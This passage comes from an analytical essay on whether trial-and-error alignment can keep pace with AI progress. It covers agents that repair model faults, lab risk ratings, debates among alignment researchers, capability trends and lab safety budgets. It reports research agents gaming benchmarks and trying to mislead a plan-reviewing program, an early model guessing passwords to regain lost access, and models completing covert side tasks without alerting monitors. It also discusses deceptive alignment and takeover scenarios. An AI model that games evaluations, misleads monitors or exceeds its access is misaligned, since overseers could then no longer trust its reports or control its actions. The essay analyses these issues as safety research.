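where s<sub>0</sub> is the model's score before training, s is its score afterwards and 1 is a perfect score. A rise from 0.6 to 0.9 gives c = 0.75. Each problem had three to five benchmarks, and the agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the c values. A method that achieved 0.9 on one benchmark and 0.1 on another would score 0.3, well below the ordinary average of 0.5. This rewards methods that improve every benchmark.

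The agents made progress on all ten problems. For each problem, their best method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains persisted when Chen and colleagues applied the methods to models up to 4.7 times larger, and the trained models behaved better in Petri's open-ended conversations in almost every comparison. Training against a single benchmark did not produce gains that carried over, so the variety of tests mattered.

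For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap, compared with 20 per cent for human researchers' ideas. The comparison favours the agents because the 28 researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts.

The repairs also lowered the models' scores for following instructions in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly damaged a model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions. With their sample sizes, however, the threshold for rejection was a drop of roughly 11 to 13 points, so the check could easily miss declines like these.

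A smaller study came closer to what a lab would need. Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet received most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data and raised the model's Petri score to 65 per cent. The released Opus 4.8, with the company's full alignment training, scored 72 per cent. Because Sonnet 5 optimised the Petri score directly, Petri could not serve as an independent check on the result.

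These experiments are good evidence that AI can speed up the repair step of the loop. They don't solve validation, because people supplied the measure of success. "Deception" here meant stating, under pressure, something the model privately knew to be false. A benchmark can expose that fault, but a deceptively aligned model would also behave well on the benchmark. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the agents need a benchmark to improve against, and that problems which appear only after days of work would be much slower to fix.

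Chen and colleagues also checked the agents for cheating and confirmed it in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 per cent. In 26 of these, an agent retested the same model to try for a higher score by chance, and in 8 an agent tried to mislead the program that reviewed its plans. None of the methods the researchers reported came from cheating, but they warn that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

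### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic has to make a judgement from all this evidence each time it releases a model. It rated the alignment risk of Opus 5 "very low" on 24 July 2026. On 22 September, it rated the risk of the model's successor, Opus 5.5, higher, at "low".

Anthropic based its rating for Opus 5 partly on comparisons with its other models. It judged Opus 5 no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which it had already rated "very low", and found it better aligned than Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 on most measures. While monitoring employees' use of Opus 5, the company found attempts to get around restrictions in fewer than 0.01 per cent of the model's responses. In one case, an early version lost access to a service and tried to log back in by guessing common passwords. Anthropic judged that such actions served the user's task and posed no significant risk.

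The company also tested whether Opus 5 could cause harm unnoticed if it tried. In SHADE-Arena, a test in which a model must complete a harmful side task without arousing a monitor's suspicion, Opus 5 succeeded about 4 to 5 per cent of the time. In a similar test on realistic software systems, it succeeded less than 1 per cent of the time. Such evidence is valuable because it doesn't assume that the model is aligned, though it does assume that the model tried its best. The company's brief check for deliberate underperformance found no sign that it had affected tests of dangerous capabilities such as hacking, but did not include these two tests.

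The comparison with Fable 5 was the weaker support for Opus 5's rating. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards, so the rating relied on an earlier judgement about a model whose worst behaviour the tests had missed. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, a review of an earlier release, thezvi had already written that the company's process "is breaking down" and was not on track to give reliable answers about Opus 5.

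Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, changed the rating to "low", citing greater uncertainty after the incidents. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 kept that rating, based on the company's general assessment from August. That assessment, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), argues that models are unlikely to be good at acting covertly, that they are very unlikely to have severe, unknown misalignment that affects their behaviour everywhere, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from misalignment that appears only in some circumstances. The report's stated limitations include the possibility that evaluation awareness is more common than the company believes.

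Opus 5.5 got the worse rating even though it had the best score of any model so far on the company's automated behavioural audit. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), the alignment tests now include longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios modelled on real incidents, and outside evaluators also examined the model before release. A worse rating despite a better score makes sense if the company learned something about its tests from the incidents. The company also deserves credit for not treating the better score as conclusive. But it has not published probabilities for "low" and "very low", so an outsider can't work out how much confidence it lost, or how many more surprises would change the rating again.

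### What would change either side's mind

Labs can now detect failures that somebody has built a good test for, and many of those that leave a trail of harmful actions. They can't yet rule out a failure that occurs only in circumstances nobody has thought to test, or a model that behaves well because it expects people to be watching. Critics and incrementalists disagree mainly about how far better audits can close that gap.

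A blind trial could give Kosoy part of the independent check she asked for. One team would train models with a wide range of hidden goals, including some that a model pursues only when it concludes it is not being tested. A second team would audit these models mixed with ordinary ones, without knowing which were which. If the auditors found the hidden goals and rarely flagged an ordinary model, critics would have to accept that audits can work on systems of that ability. The trial would need to be large. Even if the auditors found the goal in all 30 of 30 altered models, their true miss rate could still be nearly one in ten, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level.

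Critics could also reply that a planted goal may be easier to find than one that develops during ordinary training. Auditors would have a more persuasive result if they used evidence from inside an unaltered model to predict a specific kind of misconduct that no behavioural test had shown, and the model later behaved that way.

The most damaging result for incrementalists would be for researchers to deliberately misalign a model and have it pass every audit, then act on its hidden goal. The "bumpers" essay accepts that this would call the audits into question. It also concedes that failing to build such a model would be only indirect evidence of safety, because researchers can try only a few of the many ways a model can be misaligned. Incrementalists should also lose confidence if labs add tests after each incident and the next serious incident is again of a kind that no test covered.

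## Do lessons from weaker systems hold for stronger ones?

An audit can only cover a model that a lab already has. The incrementalist loop also depends on the lab's findings holding for the next model, and eventually for one that could take control if it tried. No lab can safely test whether the findings hold in that last case.

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano accused Yudkowsky of conflating two claims. Christiano accepts the first, that alignment has to work on the first critical try, but rejects the second, that people can learn nothing about alignment from experiments and failures before then. Yudkowsky defends a weaker version of the second. He wrote in *AGI Ruin* that people can gather "all sorts of information" from systems too weak to kill them, but he doubts that this information will cover the problems that matter.

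He argues that people train a system by judging its outputs and adjusting it accordingly, which is safe only while a bad output can do little harm. The alignment it learns under those conditions must then hold when it is far more capable. A more intelligent system has new options and new ways of thinking, so it may have problems that weaker systems lacked or that a patch had suppressed. Some problems may appear only once the system is dangerous. For example, no system can face a real chance to replace its programmers until it is strong enough to do so.

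Yudkowsky also made a rough guess at how many alignment problems would appear late. One such problem is that a system may change its behaviour to deceive its overseers. If this appears about halfway through the series of problems, around half of them will first arise in systems that may already be deceptive. Researchers could try to produce the later problems early, in the laboratory, but they would have to foresee all the dangerous ones, reproduce them in the right form, and find solutions that still work on the real versions.

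Christiano thinks developers have more control than this suggests. He prefers to compare training to animal breeding rather than natural selection, because developers choose what to select for. He thinks humans bred for friendliness and willingness to accept correction would quite likely show both traits across the present range of human behaviour. With careful breeders, this might fail only far beyond that range. Kosoy answered that friendly humans already exist, so breeding more of them may be much easier than aligning a superhuman AI, which nobody has done. She also thought the people being bred might learn to game the breeders' measurements.

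In *Giving AIs safe motivations*, Carlsmith describes the problem of "generalization without room for mistakes". Once an AI has an option that could end human control, safety may depend on the AI rejecting it. A fully realistic test would have to offer that option, so the test would carry the risk it was meant to rule out. Every later move into new dangerous situations raises the same problem. But Carlsmith thinks that succeeding the first time would provide meaningful evidence about the method, and that the resulting AI could help with the next move.

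He also notes that engineers sometimes succeed on the first try that matters, as they did with the Moon landing. An AI only has to behave safely in the situations it meets, not in every imaginable one. But the more capable the AI, the fewer situations are safe to test it in. For example, a system good enough at manipulating people might be dangerous even to talk to.

### Where trial and error breaks down

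In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), Wentworth makes a more general version of the argument. He argues that if developers can see and fix what goes wrong with AI, people will probably survive. If AI kills everyone, something has probably stopped developers from seeing or fixing the problem, so he thinks safety researchers should concentrate on those cases. This is a claim about where research is most useful, and someone who thought trial and error was 90 per cent likely to succeed could still accept it.

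Most of Wentworth's examples involve neither a sudden jump in capability nor a deceptive AI. In one, a software executive pays developers to reduce error messages on a dashboard. The developers make the program fail silently, and customers are no better off. Wentworth thinks training a model on human ratings works in much the same way. It fixes some faults but also favours faults the raters overlook, even when the model is too weak to plan deception.

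In another example, somebody asks an AI for a cheap fusion generator, finds that it works, and shares the design without asking whether it could be turned into a bomb. Testing the generator would not have led them to ask this. Leaded petrol also passed its obvious test, since engines ran more smoothly on it, but the harm to people took decades to show.

These cases show how trial and error can fail, but mistakes are found faster and more clearly in some fields than in others. Researchers can sometimes turn a vague problem into one they can experiment on. The executive could also check a measure that didn't affect anyone's pay. Chen and colleagues similarly tested their agents' repairs on benchmarks the agents had never seen.

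*Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* (2025) replies directly to Wentworth. It agrees with him that trial and error probably wouldn't produce a superintelligence that reliably accepts correction, but doubts that anyone can know this in advance. The essay imagines an extremely careful team, under no pressure from competitors, watching an AI that is equivalent to about a thousand brilliant people and already accepts correction in familiar situations.

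The author puts the chance of the project being ruined at 25 per cent from a jump in capability, 50 per cent from deception, and 70 per cent from confusion about what accepting correction means. If these dangers are independent, the chance of escaping all three is 0.75 × 0.5 × 0.3, or about 11 per cent. The author presents this as thinking aloud, but the figure is low for a project with better conditions than any real lab has.

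In the discussion below the essay, a critic objected that training can reward an AI for appearing to search its own mind for faults, but not for actually searching. The author compared this to teaching algebra, where a teacher can set harder questions, leave the room and ask for an essay on the principles, and each success is some evidence that the student understands. The critic replied that people who replace a hard measurement with an easy one are usually wrong about what they are measuring, and would do better to ignore the result.

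That advice goes too far, because a student who passes many varied tests probably knows some algebra, even if no single test proves it. But the critic's point is stronger for motives than for abilities. A student can't give the right answers to hard questions without some source for them, whereas a system with bad motives may need only to know which behaviour the testers want in order to pass.

### Many chances or one

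Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, renewed the argument in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A Lawfare review called its central thesis unproven, partly because it depends on what happens before anyone builds a superhuman AI. In *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), an alignment researcher similarly objected that the book divides history too sharply into "before" and "after". The researcher expects AI to pass human level in different skills at different times, and accidents to grow in size before any could be fatal, which would give people many chances to learn.

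A commenter replied that people can observe their failures and learn from them before the critical point, but after it "failure kills the observer". Even if AI crossed that point gradually, people would still have to rely afterward on lessons they learned before it.

The commenter is right that gradual progress doesn't remove this problem. The researcher argues more convincingly that there would be no warning only if some generation of models developed a hidden goal that only a takeover could satisfy, and treated a later model's success as its own. Those models would also have to hide the goal perfectly while still making mistakes at other tasks. The researcher finds this highly unlikely, but concedes that people might explain away one warning after another until they had "missed them all".

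Another participant described how warnings might stop. Suppose AI systems above some level of ability can reliably hide their aims, and a takeover becomes possible only at a much higher level. Researchers could then catch and study only the systems that hide their aims poorly, which may differ in important ways from those that hide them well. People are more likely to get a warning if a takeover becomes possible before AI systems can reliably hide their aims. A misaligned AI might also try to take over even with only a 10 per cent chance of success if it expected a stronger model with other goals to replace it.

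Carlsmith, reviewing the same book, thinks pessimists should treat the evidence from current models more evenly. If they count a model's bizarre behaviour in unfamiliar situations as evidence that alignment is hard, they should also count good behaviour in such situations as evidence that it is easier. He compares alignment to image recognition. A program that recognises cats in a way no human does may fail on pictures designed to fool it, yet still identify most new cats correctly. Similarly, an AI with strange motives might reject every dangerous option it actually encounters.

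The comparison with image recognition works best for an AI that isn't trying to deceive anyone, and Carlsmith sets deception aside when he makes it. He agrees that AI must meet far higher standards than image recognition. If an AI turned down opportunities to seize power 99.9 per cent of the time, and each choice were independent, there would be a 63 per cent chance that it took at least one of 1,000 such opportunities. Carlsmith was about to join Anthropic when he wrote the review, and he still called it extremely dangerous to rely on AI with alien motives to refuse power.

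### When the next system is different

Kosoy expects progress to be uneven. In *AI Alignment Metastrategy*, she describes two ways in which this could defeat the loop.

An innovation might change the design of AI so much that small changes to existing alignment methods would not be enough. A lab could then spend a dangerously long time looking for a new method, and much of its earlier work might be wasted. Suppose aligning a new model usually takes six months, but the new design takes two years. If the design leaks after six months, careless developers have another year and a half to build on it before anyone knows how to align it.

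Alternatively, an innovation might greatly increase capability and leave a wide gap between the best AI and the best aligned AI. Kosoy thinks this would be catastrophic if the gap were large enough to give an unaligned system a decisive advantage. A smaller gap could still grow if the innovation leaked. Careful labs might then have to catch up with careless ones that would have been too weak to win the race without the leak.

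*Foom & Doom 2* gives a specific reason to expect a change of design. Its author thinks that "brain-like" AI will replace today's language models, and that its competent behaviour will come from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. Language models learn mostly by predicting human text. The essay illustrates this with made-up chances that a model will write a difficult proof correctly:

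- 1 in 10<sup>50</sup> before any training
- 0.1 per cent after learning to predict text
- 1 per cent after training on ratings
- 30 per cent after training on answers that a program can check

About 47 of the 49 factors of ten come from predicting text. The essay argues that this stage also makes decent behaviour easy to get from language models, because they reproduce human conduct along with human knowledge. An AI that never imitated anyone could learn that people are kind to each other without wanting to be kind itself. On this view, Claude's good conduct is some evidence about current models but very little about their successors. The essay also raises concerns about language models themselves as developers train them more heavily on rewards for success.

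The "non-review" responds to this sort of argument by saying that if superintelligence needs a completely different approach, it is probably further away, and current AI is less risky than critics fear. The delay would be good news, but much of the labs' practical experience would then apply to the wrong kind of system. Some of it would still be useful. A lab can restrict what an AI has access to whatever its design, but monitoring its written reasoning works only if the AI reasons in writing.

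### A smooth curve with a sharp bend

AI progress could also leave people with too little time even if capability never jumped. Kosoy showed this by combining two of Christiano's ideas in her review of his list.

Christiano had suggested modelling AI progress with the equation

dx/dt = x²

where x is the level of capability and t is time. Growth speeds up as capability rises, because better AI does more to improve AI. If x starts at 0.1, the solution is x = 1/(10 − t), a smooth curve that shoots up without limit as t approaches 10. No real quantity becomes infinite, so the explosion marks the point at which the model stops being realistic.

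He had also argued that a new technical method usually starts out worse than the old one. The best available capability therefore follows the old method's curve until the new method overtakes it, without a jump when the curves cross. Kosoy applied this to self-improvement, where the old method is AI that helps with research in ordinary ways and the new one is AI designed specifically to improve itself. In an invented example, the new method follows dx/dt = 5x², with the solution x = 1/(5(6 − t)).

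| Time | Old method | New method | Best available |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 0.033 | 0.100 |
| 3 | 0.143 | 0.067 | 0.143 |
| 5 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| 5.5 | 0.222 | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| 5.9 | 0.244 | 2.000 | 2.000 |

At t = 5, both methods have reached 0.2, so the best available capability doesn't jump. But its growth rate rises from 0.04 to 0.2, and the time left before the explosion falls from 5 time units to 1. Capability took 5 units to double from 0.1 to 0.2, and the next doubling takes only half a unit.

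If a repair takes one unit of time, a lab that starts one at t = 5 would expect competitors to move from 0.2 to 0.25 before it finishes. With the new method, competitors would reach the explosion in that time. DeepMind's continuity assumption doesn't rule this out, since it allows progress to accelerate.

The best system's progress shows nothing unusual before t = 5, but someone who also measured the weaker method could anticipate the bend. At t = 3, the weaker method is less than half as capable as the old one but is growing at 33 per cent per unit of time, compared with 14 per cent for the old one. Incrementalists therefore have a reason to study promising methods before they produce leading systems.

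The example shows only that such a bend is possible. Christiano expects AI to get better at AI research gradually, much as it improves at other work, and sees no special threshold. Kosoy says her theoretical models support the opposite view, but she doesn't describe them in the review. A reader of the review suggested another reason for a late acceleration. Progress might be gradual until AI can do research by itself, and then much faster, because AI can think faster than people and make better use of existing computers. If so, steady progress before that threshold is weak evidence of what happens after it.

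### The record of progress so far

The research organisation Epoch AI combines many tests in its Epoch Capabilities Index. The highest score rose from 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025. Epoch AI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) puts that model at 167 in September 2026. That is a rise of about 16 points a year since GPT-5, close to Epoch AI's estimate of 14 or 15 a year since 2024. But its *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score grew about 90 per cent faster after April 2024 than before. The trend has therefore already bent once, though much less sharply than in the invented two-curve example, and more than two years of fairly steady progress followed.

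METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model has a 50 per cent chance of completing. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gave GPT-4 a horizon of 3.5 minutes and found that horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days since 2019. A later correction lowered some recent values by up to 20 per cent. The UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic have since estimated a doubling time of about four months.

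The "non-review" had used METR's results to argue that AI progress would be continuous and still had a long way to go, assuming that time horizons roughly quadruple each year. Doubling every four months means an eightfold increase each year. Progress may still be smooth at that rate, but developers have less time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) put Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon at 16 hours or more, and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with METR's current tasks. Its chart therefore can't show whether progress beyond that point is steady.

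Progress on ARC-AGI-3, a test of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, looks much less smooth. People can solve all of the puzzles. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, the best AI score was 0.5 per cent at its release in March 2026, 30.2 per cent in July and 62.7 per cent in September. The September figure is for GPT-6 Astra with the standard software that connects a model to the puzzles. The same model scored 99.9 per cent that day with different software that used features designed by OpenAI, so the gap between those two scores is not progress over time.

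A test score can rise abruptly even if the underlying skill improves gradually. Suppose a puzzle needs ten correct steps in a row. A model that gets each step right 60 per cent of the time solves 0.6 per cent of puzzles, while one that does so 95 per cent of the time solves 60 per cent. ARC-AGI-3 may not work this way, but the example shows why a sudden rise on one test is weak evidence of a jump in general ability. Such a rise may still matter for safety, because a dangerous task can also need many correct steps in a row.

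AI labs' reports about automating their own research give more reason to expect a bend in the trend. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February, although its own models made the ratings. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a researcher a few days. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry".

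Outsiders have been less impressed. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents unpublished questions from two research projects. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026), Ramez Naam saw little improvement on OpenAI's tests of real research tasks.

Both accounts could be right, because AI can take over a lot of work before it makes research much faster. If AI did 26 per cent of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would be about 35 per cent faster. A fivefold increase like the one in the invented two-curve example would require AI to take over 80 per cent of the work. Claude's share of the work has grown quickly enough that a steady capabilities index is not much reassurance about the next few years.

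These measures mainly concern how much time a lab has for repairs and how different the next model may be. They don't show whether an alignment method that works on one model will work on the next. Chen and colleagues' repairs are more relevant because they carried over to larger models, but all the models were still small and had known faults. A better test would be to take a method that worked on one generation of frontier models, apply it unchanged to the next two, and count the failures.

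A sceptical participant in the discussion of the "non-review" proposed that labs reduce failures on safety tests to nearly zero before building more capable models. Among other things, models would refuse only when appropriate and almost never lie in their written reasoning or delete whole codebases. Alternatively, researchers could reach a complete understanding of GPT-2 Small, a tiny model by current standards. The participant said that either result would substantially change their expectations, though probably not their overall view. Even a perfect record on such tests would come from situations in which failure is survivable.

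### Losing control without a jump

People could lose control even if capability rose smoothly and labs had time to repair every fault they noticed. In Kosoy's example, AI agents comply only while people can switch them off, and the example still ends with a sudden change in behaviour. Christiano described a decline without any sudden change, in a passage that Wentworth quotes at length.

Trial and error works well for goals that people can measure quickly. For example, an AI can learn how to persuade somebody to vote for a candidate by trying different messages, but it can't learn in the same way whether voting for that candidate would help bring about the society the voter wants. As AI gets better at reaching measurable goals, institutions may drift away from the purposes those goals were meant to serve. Police might reduce complaints by suppressing them, and advisers might persuade investors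 that their money is doing good whether or not it is.

Christiano described a gradual failure that he called "going out with a whimper". For a while, people could correct systems that pursued measurable goals by using better measures and new rules. Eventually this job would become too complex for people, and they would have to leave it to systems that also pursued measurable goals. There might never be a point when everyone agreed that things had gone wrong. In his 2022 list, Christiano also said there was a good chance of an abrupt AI coup, and complained that people tend to replace that possibility with less dramatic ones.

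*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose their influence without any coordinated attempt by AI to take power. Economies, states and cultures serve human interests partly because they depend on human workers, citizens and consumers. As AI takes over more of these roles, institutions have less need to keep people content. Losses in one area can make it harder to resist losses in another, as when economic power shapes political decisions. Each step could make sense to whoever took it, since a company that kept people in charge might lose business to one that didn't.

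Thousands of organisations could each use AI models as intended and together leave most people without any power. This is a serious difficulty for the loop, because the lab checks only whether a model does what its designers intend, so every AI system involved could pass validation.

The natural reply is that aligned AI could help people notice the danger and respond to it. People would start with property, votes and control of governments, and could ask AI to help them keep these. Carlsmith hopes people will have safe superintelligent AI to help them manage the transition to still more powerful AI. But an AI that faithfully serves a company will do so even where the company's interests conflict with the public's. The reply therefore works only if ordinary people have capable advisers of their own and institutions through which they can still act on the advice.

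A slow decline would also give people more time to react than a coup would. Leaded petrol shows that societies can eventually correct a harm that took decades to become clear, though they may take a long time to do it. People could still change the rules once they understood that problem, but under gradual disempowerment they would be losing that ability. Neither an alignment audit nor a capabilities index would measure the loss. A more useful test would measure how long a hospital, a bank or a government ministry could keep working with its AI switched off.

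## What labs spend on safety, and how observers explain it

If labs do only the safety work that their products need, as Kosoy alleges, their budgets should show it. To check, an outsider would need to know how much money, staff and computing power each lab gives to safety, and how much of that goes to problems no customer has noticed. The published figures cover only part of this and use different definitions of safety.

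### Money, staff and papers

Anthropic disclosed its finances in October 2026, when it filed to sell shares to the public. According to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026), the company took in $16.3bn in the first half of the year and spent $8.95bn on computing and infrastructure, up from $2.33bn in the first half of 2025. That total covers all uses of computing and doesn't show the share that went to safety, but 1 per cent of it would be about $90m, 5 per cent about $450m and 20 per cent about $1.8bn. A lab of this size could run a safety programme that looks lavish by academic standards on a small part of its computing bill.

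In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) wrote that Anthropic had raised $141bn and still had $131bn. Computing power is harder to get than money because labs must book much of it years ahead. Mowshowitz also thought the filing downplayed the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. But companies write such filings for investors, so the tone is weak evidence of how Anthropic sets its budget.

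Staff numbers are also scarce. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, grades nine AI companies on their safety practices in its *AI Safety Index* (2026). For the July edition, it asked companies roughly how many full-time technical staff worked on each safety team, and to distinguish immediate product safety, such as preventing jailbreaks, from longer-term research. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, reported at least ten people, all on product safety. OpenAI listed eight subteams and projects, Anthropic named four groups among others, and Meta named two teams, but none of the three gave staff numbers. OpenAI's list includes work on scheming and on automating alignment research, so some of its staff study problems that few customers would raise, but the list doesn't show how many.

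The institute also counted published research that might help prevent large-scale harm from misaligned or misused AI. It started with a collection by Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks labs' safety practices, and extended it to the end of May 2026.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Jan–May 2026 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 7 | 11 | 20 | 8 | 46 |
| Google DeepMind | 13 | 11 | 9 | 7 | 40 |
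| OpenAI | 2 | 12 | 9 | 5 | 28 |
| Meta | 0 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |

Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI produced 90 per cent of the papers in the count. Their combined output rose from 22 papers in 2023 to 38 in 2025, and their pace in early 2026 would give 48 over a full year. The count included no papers from xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Mistral.

Anthropic's publishing pace hardly changed between 2025 and early 2026, while its computing bill nearly quadrupled. This doesn't prove that safety's share of the bill fell, because one paper may need a single researcher and another a large team with thousands of chips. Labs also keep some results to themselves, and a company can employ safety staff without publishing any research of this kind, as Z.ai does.

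Grants to outside researchers are easier to add up. In February 2026 OpenAI committed $7.5m to the Alignment Project, a fund created by the UK's AI Security Institute. That is less than Anthropic spent on computing every four hours in the first half of 2026. Google DeepMind has a fund that distributes between $5m and $15m a year, according to the Future of Life Institute. Anthropic funds and mentors research fellows for four months at a time, and Anthropic and OpenAI offer outside researchers credit to use their models, typically up to about $1,000. The Future of Life Institute found no dedicated grant programme for outside safety research at the other six companies.

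The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, has committed $25bn to health and "AI resilience". In March 2026 it promised to invest at least $1bn of that within a year. Resilience includes independent testing and industry standards as well as basic safety research. In its answer to the survey, OpenAI did not give a split between health and resilience, or between the parts of resilience, so the $25bn cannot be treated as a budget for alignment.

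The institute's grades are informed opinions about whether the labs' efforts match the risk, and they don't measure spending either. A lab could spend heavily and still get a poor grade if the reviewers doubted that its methods would work. Seven outside experts reviewed evidence gathered up to 3 June 2026 and weighed it as they saw fit. They gave Anthropic a C+ overall, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C. For "existential safety", which covers plans for keeping advanced AI under control, research, and support for outsiders, Anthropic and OpenAI got a D+, Google DeepMind a D, and the other six companies an F.

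Outsiders may also be losing access to information they could once check. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), companies' average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, with major gaps in what they disclose about computing resources.

### OpenAI's promise of 20 per cent

On 5 July 2023, OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment, led by its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and the researcher Jan Leike, to work out within four years how to control AI much smarter than people. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI said it was "dedicating 20% of the compute we’ve secured to date to this effort" and would spend it "over the next four years" on superintelligence alignment. It called the new team its "chief basic research bet" but expected many other teams to contribute.

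The pledge covered a fifth of the compute OpenAI had "secured to date", so the amount was fixed as of July 2023. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units by then, used 100 units in the following year, and doubled its use each year after that. The 20 units it had promised would be 1.3 per cent of the 1,500 it used over the four years. Many people understood the promise to be larger. The South China Morning Post reported that the work would take up a fifth of OpenAI's computing power, and Leike himself wrote that "20% of compute is not a small amount", in a tweet quoted in AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

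OpenAI disbanded the team in less than a year. Leike announced his resignation in May 2024, two days after Sutskever left, and OpenAI told the roughly 25 remaining members that it was ending the team and moving them to other work. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled for compute.

Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous*, then cited about six unnamed people familiar with the team, who all told Fortune that it never received anything close to 20 per cent. It got a far smaller amount through the company's ordinary quarterly budget, and managers routinely turned down its requests for extra chips between budgets. The team published an experiment in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but one source said the shortage had prevented more ambitious work. The same source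 said nobody told the team how OpenAI would calculate the 20 per cent. It could have meant 5 per cent a year, or 1 or 2 per cent at first and most of the compute in the fourth year.

The sources disagreed about when the compute shortage began. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever and other board members fired Sam Altman, the chief executive, who then returned. Sutskever never came back to work, so the team lost the one person with enough influence to argue for its share of compute. Another source said the shortage had existed from the start. People who wanted more compute for the team may not be neutral, but Leike said much the same under his own name. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment.

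In a letter to US senators later in 2024, OpenAI said it had promised at least 20 per cent of the compute it had secured to "AI safety" over several years. It said it had always meant this for safety work across the company and was still keeping the promise. The announcement supports part of this answer. OpenAI wrote that it expected many teams to contribute, and the four-year period it set runs until July 2027, so it could have given Superalignment very little in the first year without breaking the literal promise.

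But the letter also broadened the pledge's purpose from superintelligence alignment, as originally announced, to "AI safety", which can include making today's chatbot harder to jailbreak. If OpenAI counts that work, it could fulfil the pledge with safety measures its product needs anyway, as one would expect if Kosoy's charge is right. OpenAI could show whether it counts such work by publishing what it has included in the 20 per cent.

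Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thanked Leike publicly and promised to keep improving safety work to match the stakes of each new model. They described an approach based much more on testing models under development than on theoretical ways to make later ones safe. This is a reasonable statement of incrementalism, but OpenAI made it while closing the team it had set up to prepare for future systems.

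### What the research is about

Product value should also affect which topics researchers choose. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) looked for this effect in the papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They found 80 papers about developing AI safely and sorted them into nine approaches. Because labs may keep work private, the researchers also considered companies' incentives to pursue each approach. They identified three areas with few or no papers where those incentives were unlikely to strengthen: "model organisms" (models deliberately misaligned so that researchers can study misalignment), the safety of many AI systems interacting, and designs intended to be safe from the outset.

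That was a fair picture of 2024, but one of the three areas, model organisms, has since changed. By 2026, Anthropic offered research fellowships in it, and staff from all three labs were mentoring outside researchers on the subject. Customers have no obvious use for a deliberately misaligned model, so labs do sometimes take up work with little immediate commercial value, although the fellowships don't show how much the labs spend on it.

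Strauss and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, used a wider definition of safety. They examined 9,439 papers on generative AI published by five companies and six universities between January 2020 and March 2025, and classed 1,178, or one in eight, as work on safety and reliability. They found that companies increasingly concentrated their research on alignment and testing before release, and focused less on problems that appear in use, such as bias. They also found large gaps in research on hallucinations, misinformation, addictive features, and the use of AI in healthcare and finance.

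Commercial incentive doesn't fully explain these results. A model that hallucinates less would be easier to sell, yet hallucination was one of the gaps. Incentive better explains the gap on addictive features, since a company might lose revenue by investigating them. Alignment research could fit either way, because it includes both training a model to follow instructions, which improves the product, and studying whether a model would deceive its developers, which may not.

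The Future of Life Institute's count can't show whether labs favour commercially useful topics, because it leaves out commercially useful work, namely papers on hallucinations and research focused on capability. Even a count that included those papers would be incomplete, since companies have reasons to keep their most valuable methods secret.

Interpretability is the most disputed case. In the discussion of *a rocket interpretability analogy*, one participant thought commercial incentives explained only a small part of its popularity. They argued that interpretability offers well-defined projects and quick feedback, while much of the research that might align a superintelligence offers neither and is miserable to work on. They added that labs often choose topics based on their leaders' tastes and which researchers are free. Others emphasised careers, because young researchers who learn interpretability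 also learn machine-learning engineering, and labs can easily judge such work when hiring. Observers separately dispute whether interpretability also helps labs build stronger models.

On this view, a lab could neglect hard problems because its researchers prefer projects they can finish, without any thought of profit. Google DeepMind's interpretability team moved in that direction in December 2025, when it gave up the ambition of fully reverse-engineering neural networks in favour of more practical goals and relied more on substitute tasks to measure progress. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute thought labs relied too much on tools for noticing misalignment, and objected that "detection is not prevention".

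### Safety while it is cheap

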